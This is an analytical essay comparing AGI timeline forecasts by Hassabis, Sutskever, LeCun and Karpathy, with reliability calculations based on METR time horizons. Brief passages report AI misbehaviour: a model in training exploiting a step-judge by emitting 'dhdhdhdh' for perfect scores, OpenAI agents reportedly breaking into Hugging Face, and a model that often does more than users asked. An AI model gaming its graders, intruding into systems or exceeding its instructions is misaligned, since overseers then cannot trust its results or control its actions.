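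Two months later he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The profile contrasts his new estimate of two to three years with the three to five he had given earlier in 2026. He has become more optimistic, mainly by no longer allowing for a long delay. Counted from June 2026, the earlier estimate ran from the middle of 2029 to the middle of 2031. Counted from October, the new one runs from late 2028 to late 2029, so the early end came forward by about eight months and the late end by about twenty. Between January and October, the early end came forward by a little over two years and the late end by more than six.

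The new date is hard to reconcile with even odds that AGI needs an undiscovered idea. Nobody can schedule a discovery, so if there is a real chance that AGI needs one, there should also be a real chance that it arrives late. Perhaps by October he thought known methods would probably suffice, or DeepMind had found something promising. He may also have been giving a reporter his best guess and leaving out the unlikely cases. The coverage of the profile by Tom's Guide and Exame (2026) doesn't settle this, because it gives the new date but no number of breakthroughs, and the missing abilities that Tom's Guide lists come from the April interview with Y Combinator. Reporting "one or two breakthroughs, in two to three years" as a single forecast would be wrong, since he gave the two parts about six months apart.

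### What he says has changed

Hassabis gave his clearest reasons in May, when he spoke to Axios after the developer conference. He cited the confidence in the technical path and the arrival of agents, saying that people could now see agents really working and imagine how useful they would be in another year. He had been more cautious in April, when he told Y Combinator that people were running dozens of agents for 40 hours, but that he had not yet seen results that justified the effort. He expected those results to come, and thought people had begun to find the really valuable uses only in the previous couple of months.

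He also described what he called soft self-improvement. Models weren't yet improving themselves, but coding agents were making the engineers who build them much more productive. This could bring AGI closer without changing the number of breakthroughs needed, because researchers who can try more ideas in a month should find the right one sooner. That would be a good reason to expect AGI earlier, although he didn't say how much time he expected it to save. He told Axios that he also meant some of his language in May to make governments and economists pay attention.

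Reporters have offered other explanations for the October date. Tom's Guide credits progress with agents, but it relies on the May interview. The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, links the new estimate partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. But it doesn't quote him making that link, and investors can have confidence in a company's drug research without expecting AGI soon. None of these accounts reports that DeepMind has solved continual learning or made any comparable discovery.

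### Marcus's "Hassabis vs Hassabis"

Marcus complains that Hassabis has been inconsistent about when AGI will arrive. In January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it was five to ten years away. About four months later, he told an audience at Stanford that it would come "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus agrees with the January estimate. He thinks AGI isn't close and won't arrive this decade, for the same reasons that Hassabis gave at Davos.

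Strictly speaking, the two statements don't contradict each other, since five years from January 2026 is January 2031, which is within a year of 2030. But the middle of the range moved from about mid-2033 to 2030, a large change for four months. Marcus leaves out the estimates in between, from February and April, which moved in the same direction. They make it look more like Hassabis was changing his mind than telling two audiences different things. Still, Hassabis said in April that he hadn't really changed his mind, so Marcus has some reason to be suspicious.

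There is little sign that Hassabis gave an earlier date because he loosened his definition of AGI. In January, February, April and October, he described AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. He may have dropped one requirement. At Davos he said AGI also needed physical intelligence and that robotics was still "way off", but he didn't repeat this when he defined AGI for Stebbings. Dropping the requirement would make AGI easier to reach, but he may simply have given a shorter answer.

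The change in his view of breakthroughs was too small to account for the new date. Suppose AGI would take four years if scaling were enough and eight if it weren't. Lowering the chance that it needs a breakthrough from 70% to 50% would then cut the average wait by less than a year, from 6.8 years to 6, but his estimate moved by about three years. Most of that move must have come from a change in how fast he expected the work to go, whether on the missing ideas or on everything else. This agrees with what he said in May about agents and more productive engineers.

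Marcus's argument about the evidence is stronger. At Davos, Hassabis said that models were nowhere near the kind of invention he requires, and named several abilities they lacked. At the end of April he told Y Combinator that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were still unsolved, and that he expected AGI in about 2030. His date had moved by years, but he hadn't said that any of the missing abilities had been solved. He could reasonably reply that agents had made him more confident of solving these problems in time. But that confidence depends largely on work that outsiders can't see, and he hasn't said publicly which of the missing abilities is now closer or how he knows.

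## The view that a new era of research is needed

Sutskever blames one underlying weakness, whereas Hassabis lists several missing abilities. Sutskever thinks current models generalize far worse than people do, and that scaling up present methods won't fix this. He made this case on 25 November 2025 in a long conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, and has added little about the research itself since.

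### Why he thinks the age of scaling is over

Sutskever dates one age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. For the next eight years researchers mostly tinkered to see what would work. After GPT-3 and the scaling laws appeared, everyone turned to scaling. He thinks the word itself had an effect, because anyone who hears "scaling" knows what to do next. He says "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and the field ended up with more companies than ideas.

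Sutskever gives two reasons why research has to take over again. One is that pretraining will run out of data. This does little to settle the question, since developers had already moved much of their computing power to RL. The other is his judgment that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He offers no calculation for this. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier for illustration, a hundredfold increase in computing power would lower a model's loss by about 21%. Amodei and Sutskever could agree on that figure and still disagree about what the model would then be able to do.

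He also thinks that testing ideas takes little computing power. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips. The Transformer's inventors used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment, which he guesses would equal about two of today's. Patel objected that people adopted the Transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, Sutskever's company, would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, while public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Sutskever replied that the larger companies divide their computing power among many projects and products, and that SSI had enough to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was right.

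The history he cites shows that researchers can find an important idea with modest resources. It is weaker evidence that they can recognize one with so few. When Hassabis calls computing power the biggest bottleneck, he is talking mostly about recognizing important ideas.

### Why models learn worse than people

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practised for 10,000 hours and one who practised for 100, and likened models to the first. Developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate variations and train the model on all of them. The model can then readily apply every standard technique, but Sutskever sees no reason to expect it to show good judgment in other work. The comparison describes the difference between the students well but doesn't explain it. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours of practice,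 Sutskever said only that such people have "it" and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

He suggests that models do so well on evaluations, the standard tests that developers publish, yet disappoint in ordinary use because of how developers choose what to train on in RL. Developers use all the data in pretraining, but they have to choose for RL, and he has heard that every company has teams that keep making new environments for it. He suspects that these teams take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to, because they want the model to look good on release. Patel joked that the researchers were the ones gaming the reward.

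This explanation works only if models also generalize poorly. If a model carried skills over to new work as people do, training it for the tests would also make it better at nearly everything else. Amodei expects this to happen once the training environments are varied enough.

If Sutskever is right, a high test score is weak evidence that a model generalizes well. But GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against his view. He could fairly answer that these are small games and that outsiders don't know how much similar practice the model had, but one would still expect a worse result if models generalize "dramatically worse than people."

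A child who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 164 million words, or some 220 million tokens, by the age of 15. Llama 3 trained on nearly 70,000 times as many tokens. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

Amodei answers that a training run also does part of what evolution did for humans. Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But he doesn't think evolution could have prepared people for mathematics or programming, which are far too recent. People still learn both quickly and reliably, so he concludes that they may have "better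 machine learning, period".

That is a good argument against the idea that people are born with specific knowledge of these subjects. It is weaker against Amodei, who could say that evolution produced a general ability to learn and that training on trillions of tokens gradually produces one too. Which of them is right depends on how well a trained model learns something new. On that question, Sutskever cites models' mistakes and Amodei cites how much they learn within a context window.

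### The value function and what it leaves unexplained

The value function, the running estimate that Sutskever wants developers to use more in RL, has a simple definition. If *s* is the state of the work so far and *R* is the final score, then

*V*(*s*) = the expected value of *R*, given *s*.

Suppose a model working on a proof starts down a path that it gives a 60% chance of success, and after a thousand steps it lowers the estimate to 10%. That drop is a training signal that can immediately make the model less likely to choose the path again, even if it never finishes the proof. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek's researchers had found such estimates hard to learn, because there are so many possible lines of reasoning and a wrong idea often leads back to a right one. Sutskever called this objection a lack of faith in deep learning.

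Sutskever thinks people have a very good internal sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately how badly it is going without an outside score, and is ready for the road after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of the mechanism. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever treats the case as a hint, and a single case recalled from memory is weak evidence.

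He told Patel that the value function isn't the breakthrough he has in mind, because a developer could get the same results without one, only more slowly. The human value function also raises the problem of generalization, because it works robustly in situations that neither evolution nor experience prepared it for, and he can't explain in public why it does.

### Five to twenty years

Patel asked how long it would take to get a system that can learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. "I think like 5 to 20," Sutskever said, and confirmed that he meant years. Counted from the interview, that is the end of 2030 to the end of 2045. The range starts at almost the same time as the one Hassabis gave two months later, but extends nearly ten years further.

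Sutskever's forecast is for a system that can learn, and it need not be able to do every job when it first appears. He thinks the term AGI caught on mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and that it sets the wrong target. If an AGI must already be able to do every job, a human being isn't one either, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which its makers would send out to become a programmer or a doctor, learning on the job by trial and error.

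In the meantime, Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He thinks the companies would still earn enormous revenues, though perhaps not profits, and that their models would all look much alike. He gave no date, but he didn't object when Patel suggested a couple more years. Progress in 2026 shows no sign of such a stall, but those two years aren't over.

Patel never asked him how many breakthroughs remain, and his account gives little basis for a number. He believes that "some machine learning principle" lies behind human learning, which sounds like one big idea. He also expects developers to change their approach with each increase in AI's abilities, in ways he says he can't yet spell out. In the kind of research he describes, people try one thing after another and learn what was missing when something works, so they can't list the remaining breakthroughs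 in advance.

When Patel asked how developers should rethink training to make models learn as people do, Sutskever did not share his ideas. Without a stated mechanism, nobody outside SSI can check why his forecast is 5 to 20 years rather than 50 to 200, or whether the work is on schedule. The system's absence at the end of 2035 would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because if the chance is spread evenly over his range, there is only a one-in-three chance that the system will exist by then.

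He replied that people already learn in this way, so a method exists, and that a company has ordinary commercial reasons to keep its ideas about that method private. He admitted that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which is a possible obstacle. His reply is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that such a system is possible. People could see from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. His dates rest on his judgment, which has a very good record, and on experiments that he hasn't published.

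Another reason to want those results is that strong belief in a wrong idea could keep a company working on it for years. Sutskever says a researcher needs a "top-down belief" about how things must be, founded on beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain, to keep going when experiments contradict it, because sometimes the idea is right and the program has a bug.

### What SSI has shown since

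When Sutskever took over as chief executive in July 2025, he wrote to staff and investors that "we know what to do", according to SSI's *Updates* (2025). He was more cautious with Patel that November. He called SSI an attempt to find out whether some promising ideas about generalization were correct, and said the company had made quite good progress over the past year.

On 27 July 2026 he went further, saying "We have research that is worthy of scaling up" in the announcement of a long-term partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA (2026). NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin systems are to give SSI about ten times as much computing power, within 12 months according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. NVIDIA also invested an undisclosed amount in SSI, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, as Verdict noted. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*,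 Singh cites an estimate by The Economist that SSI has raised $8 billion in all.

Sutskever told Patel that a small laboratory could prove an idea but that building the very best system would take much more computing power, so buying this much is consistent with what he said. If SSI has proved its idea, the purchase is the natural next step. He has described the research only as concerning "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia says it invested after getting "rare access" to the work, so at least one technically capable outsider has seen it and was impressed. But Nvidia also sells the chips, which makes its endorsement weaker evidence than a published result.

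A few weeks later, reports emerged that SSI was about to release a model that keeps learning while people use it. The first came from Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, who said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to launch its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the model. The same day the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but said he was passing on an unverified rumour. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, put these posts together and concluded that they pointed to Sutskever.

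The most specific claim appeared in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Unnamed experts told the Israeli newspaper that the model apparently updates its weights as it reads a document, and that SSI seemed to have prevented the loss of older knowledge that such updates usually cause. Globes also quoted an unnamed Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company and said it knew everything he had written in 15 years. Even if accurate, his account doesn't show that the weights changed, because a system that searched a large archive and put the relevant passages into its context window could give the same impression.

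Sutskever said nothing, and August passed without a release. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had looked into Baker's claim at the time and still gave only an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026. By 14 November, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), SSI had published no model, product, paper or demonstration in the 29 months since its founding, and FutureSearch had lowered its forecast for the rest of the year to 5%. No primary source has confirmed that the model exists. However, SSI has just arranged to increase its computing power tenfold and may well be at the start of a long training run, so the lack of a release isn't evidence that its research has failed.

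### LeCun's stronger claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, goes further than Sutskever. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Sutskever expects the present approach to stop producing progress, but he hasn't ruled out building the missing principle into something much like today's models. LeCun thinks developers are training models on the wrong material and towards the wrong objective.

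LeCun's argument about training material starts from the same example of the learner driver. He often says that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes, around twice the size of Llama 3's training text at four bytes a token. On this estimate, children learn from a great deal of video, and a teenager can drive after ten hours of practice because years of watching have already taught him how objects move. Sutskever, who mentioned the driving example to Patel, thinks evolution may explain much of that ability, so he relies on mathematics and programming as examples instead. Those skills are harder for LeCun's argument to explain, because people don't learn to program by watching the world.

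LeCun's alternative, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is a world model that predicts in abstract terms. He calls the design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder *E*, turns the visible part of a video, *x*, and the hidden part, *y*, into short numerical summaries. A second network, *P*, tries to predict the hidden part's summary from the visible part's, and training reduces the error

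‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖².

The system doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Training must prevent a trivial solution in which *E* gives every input the same summary and the error falls to zero. To act, the system would predict the results of several possible actions and choose the one that brings it closest to its goal.

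In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple robot arm movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is evidence that the method works for physical tasks, but it is far from showing that the method leads to human-level intelligence. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year and founded AMI Labs to develop such models.

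His timelines are less extreme than his view of language models. In October 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that something else would replace the current language-model paradigm in three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. The second forecast is easier to check than Sutskever's, because anyone will be able to see whether the leading systems of 2030 are still built around a language model.

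## The view that reliable agents will take about a decade

Karpathy expects AI methods to change much less than LeCun does. In October 2025 he guessed that the leading systems of 2035 would still be giant neural networks trained in roughly today's way, but much bigger and somewhat different in design. Even so, he thought good agents were about ten years away, because they still had so many separate problems.

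### An agent that one could hire

Karpathy said this would be the decade of agents, in response to people in the industry who had been calling 2025 the year of agents. When Patel asked him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* what would take so long, he said, "Actually making it work." By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire, and his test was whether Patel would give it the work that Patel's staff did. Karpathy said Patel couldn't, because agents weren't intelligent enough, handled material other than text poorly, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. But he used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, every day and found them extremely impressive.

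The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that this definition was demanding. He agreed that agents able to replace an employee and learn on the job wouldn't arrive in 2025. But he uses "agent" for a model that runs tools in a loop until it finishes a task, and he said that programming agents of this kind were already here and very good. He and Karpathy hardly disagreed about the technology. Much of what later looked like a reversal by Karpathy concerned agents in Willison's sense.

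Fortune reported that, a few days after the interview, Karpathy described his timeline as "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. If that multiple applies to the full decade, he was comparing it with forecasts of one or two years. Amodei's hunch that his "country of geniuses" will arrive in one to three years is close to that.

### A long list of tractable problems

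Karpathy had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. Agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine to combine the calculations of eight chips, and they kept trying to make him use the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need and used outdated commands. He thought they had seen the usual approach so often that they couldn't take in an unusual one. They did better with routine code, and with rewriting one component in Rust, a language he didn't know well. For the Rust rewrite, he had a version he understood and tests to check the new one.

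Patel said that many people who expect very fast progress assume AI will soon automate AI research, which consists largely of writing code that nobody has written before. Karpathy agreed that the models were not very good at writing such code, and that this was part of the reason his timelines were longer.

He described some of the other gaps by comparing a model to a brain, though he warned that the analogy is imperfect. The Transformer might correspond to the cortex, but he saw no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories. He said models also lack anything like sleep. He would like a model to review the day's context and train a small set of weights on the result, perhaps a separate set for each user.

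One obstacle is that a model's own reflections make poor training material. Each looks fine on its own, but ten reflections on the same book chapter will be nearly identical, just as ChatGPT seems to tell only about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. Karpathy thought developers could probably push a model towards more variety, but it might then start using very rare words or even a language of its own.

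RL has a different weakness. It rewards every step that led to a right answer, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called learning from a single final score "sucking supervision through a straw". Developers have tried using a second model to judge each step, but the model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors. In one case the scores suddenly became perfect because the judge gave full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string it had not been trained on. Adding that string to the judge's training data prevents only that exploit. Sutskever is more hopeful about estimating progress during a task, although he too would have to stop the model from exploiting the estimates.

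Karpathy expected a major update to the training algorithms that would let models review their own work, and he thought the field needed "three or four or five more" such updates. This is the closest he came to giving a number, and it is higher than Hassabis's. But he mostly agreed when Patel suggested that he wasn't expecting any giant paradigm shifts. He expected data, chips, software and algorithms all to improve, with none of them dominating, which he summed up as "Everything plus 20%." His updates might resemble the addition of RL for reasoning, which Amodei counts as more scaling and Altman as a new paradigm. Karpathy does think new ideas are needed, but he expects them to keep arriving in the course of ordinary work, as they have throughout his career.

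He had tested this picture on a small scale a few years earlier, when he reproduced a network that LeCun built in 1989 to recognize handwritten digits. Applying algorithmic improvements from the next 33 years halved its error rate. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much training data and much longer training. One experiment on digits can't show how agents will progress, but most claims in this dispute have no comparable measurement to support them.

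Karpathy based the ten-year estimate on intuition, after watching people make predictions about AI for about 15 years. He felt that the problems were surmountable but difficult, and that they averaged out to a decade. He gave no estimates for the individual problems. A forecast that covers many problems should be steadier than one that depends on a single discovery, since some problems will take less time than expected and others more. But the total depends heavily on how many problems people can work on at once. Ten problems that take two years each would take 20 years in sequence but two years in parallel. Extra engineers, or agents that can do engineering, would also speed up this work more reliably than they would produce a discovery.

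### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, and much of his intuition comes from that work. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took him around Palo Alto in a car that drove itself perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. In October 2025 he still didn't consider self-driving finished. Waymo had few cars and they weren't yet economical, and he suspected that remote staff were helping more than passengers realized, though he admitted he didn't know the details.

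Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, but the product needs a second (99%), a third (99.9%) and perhaps several more, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." Each nine raises the success rate by less than the one before, but still requires removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures. He thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

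Karpathy thinks the gap between a demonstration and a product is especially large where failure can do serious harm, as in driving. He said the same is true of professional software, because one mistake could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He made an exception for casual programs that nobody depends on.

Patel objected that self-driving took so long largely because engineers first had to give cars reliable perception and some common sense. Language models already have much of this, he argued, so putting agents into a new line of work might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because he thought the models still had many gaps. Patel's objection does weaken the comparison with self-driving. Office work also differs from driving in that someone can usually check it before it does any harm. An agent can run tests,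 ask another agent to review its work or show a person a draft, whereas a car has to act correctly straight away.

### What small error rates do to long tasks

Reliability matters so much for agents because their errors accumulate. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. For 100 steps:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
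|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

An agent can therefore look nearly perfect in a short demonstration and still fail at most long jobs. The table's success rates are too low for agents that correct their own mistakes. For them, *p* should be the chance that a step is either right the first time or corrected later.

The same reasoning applies to time. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If failures come at a constant rate and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

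*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

and the longest task that the model completes with probability *p* is

*t* = *h* · ln(1/*p*) / ln 2.

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

For that model to do a full eight-hour day of work with 99% reliability, its horizon would have to grow about 34-fold, or slightly more than five doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the growth would take about 20 months. METR's figures range from 89 days per doubling since 2024 to about seven months over 2019 to 2025, so it could take anywhere from 15 months to three years.

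Each additional nine of reliability requires a tenfold longer horizon, or 3.3 doublings. If the horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, every nine takes the same time, as Karpathy says. That time is about 13 months at four months per doubling, but his experience at Tesla suggests 20 to 30 months. At the Tesla pace, a model with a 16-hour horizon would need roughly two and a half to four years to reach 99% on a full day's work, and about two more years to reach 99.9%. Adding nines would not by itself take a decade from that starting point unless the job required more nines or progress slowed.

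### How METR's measurements compare

These calculations assume that a model fails at a constant rate, but METR's measurements fit that assumption poorly. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about an hour and a half, but the estimated ratio was 0.09. METR has since revised its estimates, by up to 20% for recent models in March 2026, but a correction of that size wouldn't close the gap.

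METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in March 2026. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the ratio of the first to the second was at most 0.19, still well below 0.32.

A likely explanation is that models are excellent at some kinds of work and poor at others. The constant-rate formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. A model with uneven ability will fail some short tasks and finish some very long ones, so its success rate falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. This makes its 80% horizon short compared with its 50% horizon.

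METR fits a gradually falling curve of this sort, in which the chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where a smaller *β* means a flatter curve. The two horizons for Mythos Preview give a *β* of about 0.84 if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, and those for Opus 4.5 give about 0.58. Extending these curves to 99% is speculative, but it shows how much depends on the assumption:

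| Assumption | 99% horizon | Doublings needed to reach 8 hours | Time at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 14 minutes | 5.1 | 20 months |
| Constant failure rate, starting from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon | 8 minutes | 5.8 | 23 months |
| Mythos Preview's curve | 4 minutes | 6.8 | 27 months |
| A 50% horizon of 16 hours with Opus 4.5's flatter curve | 22 seconds | 10.3 | 41 months |

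The shortfall could therefore double the wait. A longer 50% horizon can also mean a shorter 99% horizon. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is more than 16 hours and its 80% horizon stays the same, its curve is flatter and its 99% horizon is shorter than four minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs enough tasks near that length, and enough longer ones that the model fails. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the result depends on a few of them and on the shape of the fitted curve. The 80% figure of about three hours is more reliable. A 99% horizon would be harder to measure than either, since a model that reliable would fail only two of 200 tasks, and two faulty tasks could produce the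 same result.

Even the slowest row of the table ends in 2029, well before Karpathy's decade is up. He could still be right, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, while an intern also has to remember last week's instructions and work out what the boss wants. But few employers expect an intern to be 99% reliable over a full day, since they notice and correct the intern's mistakes. If 90% were enough, the constant-rate formula would require fewer than two doublings.

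### What changed in December 2025

Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed about ten weeks after the interview. On 26 December he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the new tools to a machine thrown down from another planet without a manual, 凤凰网 reported. In January he said that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" the month before, and that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading, according to The Decoder.

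He was more definite in February. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", although he added that there were "a number of asterisks". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes an example he gave. He asked in plain English for a dashboard to analyse video, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems on its own as they came up. He said the work would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

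By March he had almost stopped writing code. Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that he used to write 80% of his code himself and leave 20% to an agent, but in December he noticed that the proportions had reversed. He thought he had probably not typed a line since. He told the No Priors podcast that trying to find out what agents could do had put him in a "state of psychosis". He had also put an agent in charge of the lights, heating, pool and security cameras at his house, and it messages him when a delivery arrives.

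The Decoder credited Opus 4.5, among other models, with changing Karpathy's mind. METR's results suggest that it would fail one in five half-hour tasks, which is far too often to leave it unsupervised. But Karpathy gave it work, reviewed the results and sent it back when it went wrong. With that supervision, an agent becomes very useful long before it is reliable, so his experience is compatible with the march of nines. He made a similar distinction in an April talk to startup founders. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, he said that casual users can now build things they couldn't build before, but professionals remain responsible for their software and have to keep up its quality.

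In a post from the same month, copied on Thread Reader, he complained that many people were judging AI by a free version of ChatGPT they had tried the year before. In October 2026, by then at Anthropic, he estimated that six billion people had barely used a language model and another one to two billion used free chatbots now and then, besides much smaller groups of professionals and insiders. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* says he meant these numbers to be rough. They are plausible, since a Microsoft report cited by 凤凰网 found that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64, about a billion people, used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026.

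According to Business Today, Karpathy wrote that "the majority of professionals still see only a modest uplift", while a small group could now do in weeks what would have taken very experienced people years. Most of that group work in programming and mathematics. IlSoftware.it reported that he thinks the gains are clearest where someone can state a goal, give the agent tools and check the result. This fits Amodei's doubt about work that nobody can quickly check. It also means Karpathy's experience as a programmer is a poor guide to how soon an agent could replace, say, one of Patel's editors.

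He also said that people were struggling to keep up with what agents produce. Months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, people were still piecing together what had happened. This makes the missing nines more important. A person can make up for an unreliable agent by reviewing every result, but nobody can read everything that thousands of agents write in a week. The agents therefore have to make fewer mistakes, or other software has to catch more of them.

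### What he withdrew and what he kept

Karpathy withdrew his claim that coding agents weren't much use for serious work. That weakens one of his reasons for expecting slow progress, that agents handled unfamiliar code too poorly to help much with AI research. He has since had an agent run research experiments on its own. If agents can speed up work on the other problems he listed, ten years looks too long for the ones that are mainly engineering.

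He doesn't appear to have withdrawn the rest. In February he still said that agents needed "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas". *Sequoia Ascent 2026*, a summary of his April talk that an AI model wrote and he checked, says that "we have crossed a new threshold" but still has "Jagged Intelligence" in its title. He hasn't said that continual learning is solved or that each additional nine of reliability now takes less work.

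He also does not seem to have given a new date for AGI, or for an agent that someone could hire. His old estimate, counted from the interview, still points to about 2035. Given how strongly he describes the progress of 2026, it is reasonable to guess that he would now name an earlier year, but "coding agents basically work" is a much smaller claim than saying that AGI is near.

Some of the faults he listed in 2025, including trouble operating a computer, have become less severe, but others were still easy to find at the end of November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and often does more than anyone asked. He says most of the feedback he saw was negative. Altman called the model's intelligence extraordinary but admitted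 that OpenAI still had to make it nicer to work with. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, so a model could keep getting better at them for a long time without getting any better at working out what users want.

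## How the answers depend on what is meant by AGI and by a breakthrough

Karpathy estimated ten years for an agent that someone could hire as an intern, while Amodei estimated one to three years for a country of Nobel-level systems. These estimates can't be meaningfully compared without accounting for their different targets. Counts of remaining breakthroughs are also hard to compare, because what one person calls a breakthrough another may call routine improvement.

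### Six targets under one name

The table gives each person's latest public estimate, with dates counted from when he spoke.

| Speaker | Target | Breakthroughs still needed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Every cognitive ability of the human mind, including invention; at Davos he added physical skill | One or two, though in April 2026 he gave even odds on whether any were needed | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
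| Sutskever | A system that can learn any job as people do | No number | End of 2030 to end of 2045 |
| Karpathy | Any economically valuable task, done at least as well as a person does it | Three to five more updates to training algorithms, but no giant paradigm shift | About 2035, for an agent one could hire |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Perhaps none | Early 2027 to early 2029, as a 50/50 hunch |
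| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | None stated; Altman has mentioned many medium-sized ones | Already here, in Brockman's personal view; by about 2028, according to Altman |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | No number | Even odds by 2028 |

Hassabis sets the broadest target for AGI. He explained why in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with his Google colleague Manyika. The human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so he thinks we won't know a system is fully general until it can match everything the brain's design has achieved. No single person could meet this standard, because it includes the best that any human has done. According to Marcus's transcript, he mentioned Picasso, Mozart and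 elite athletes at Davos.

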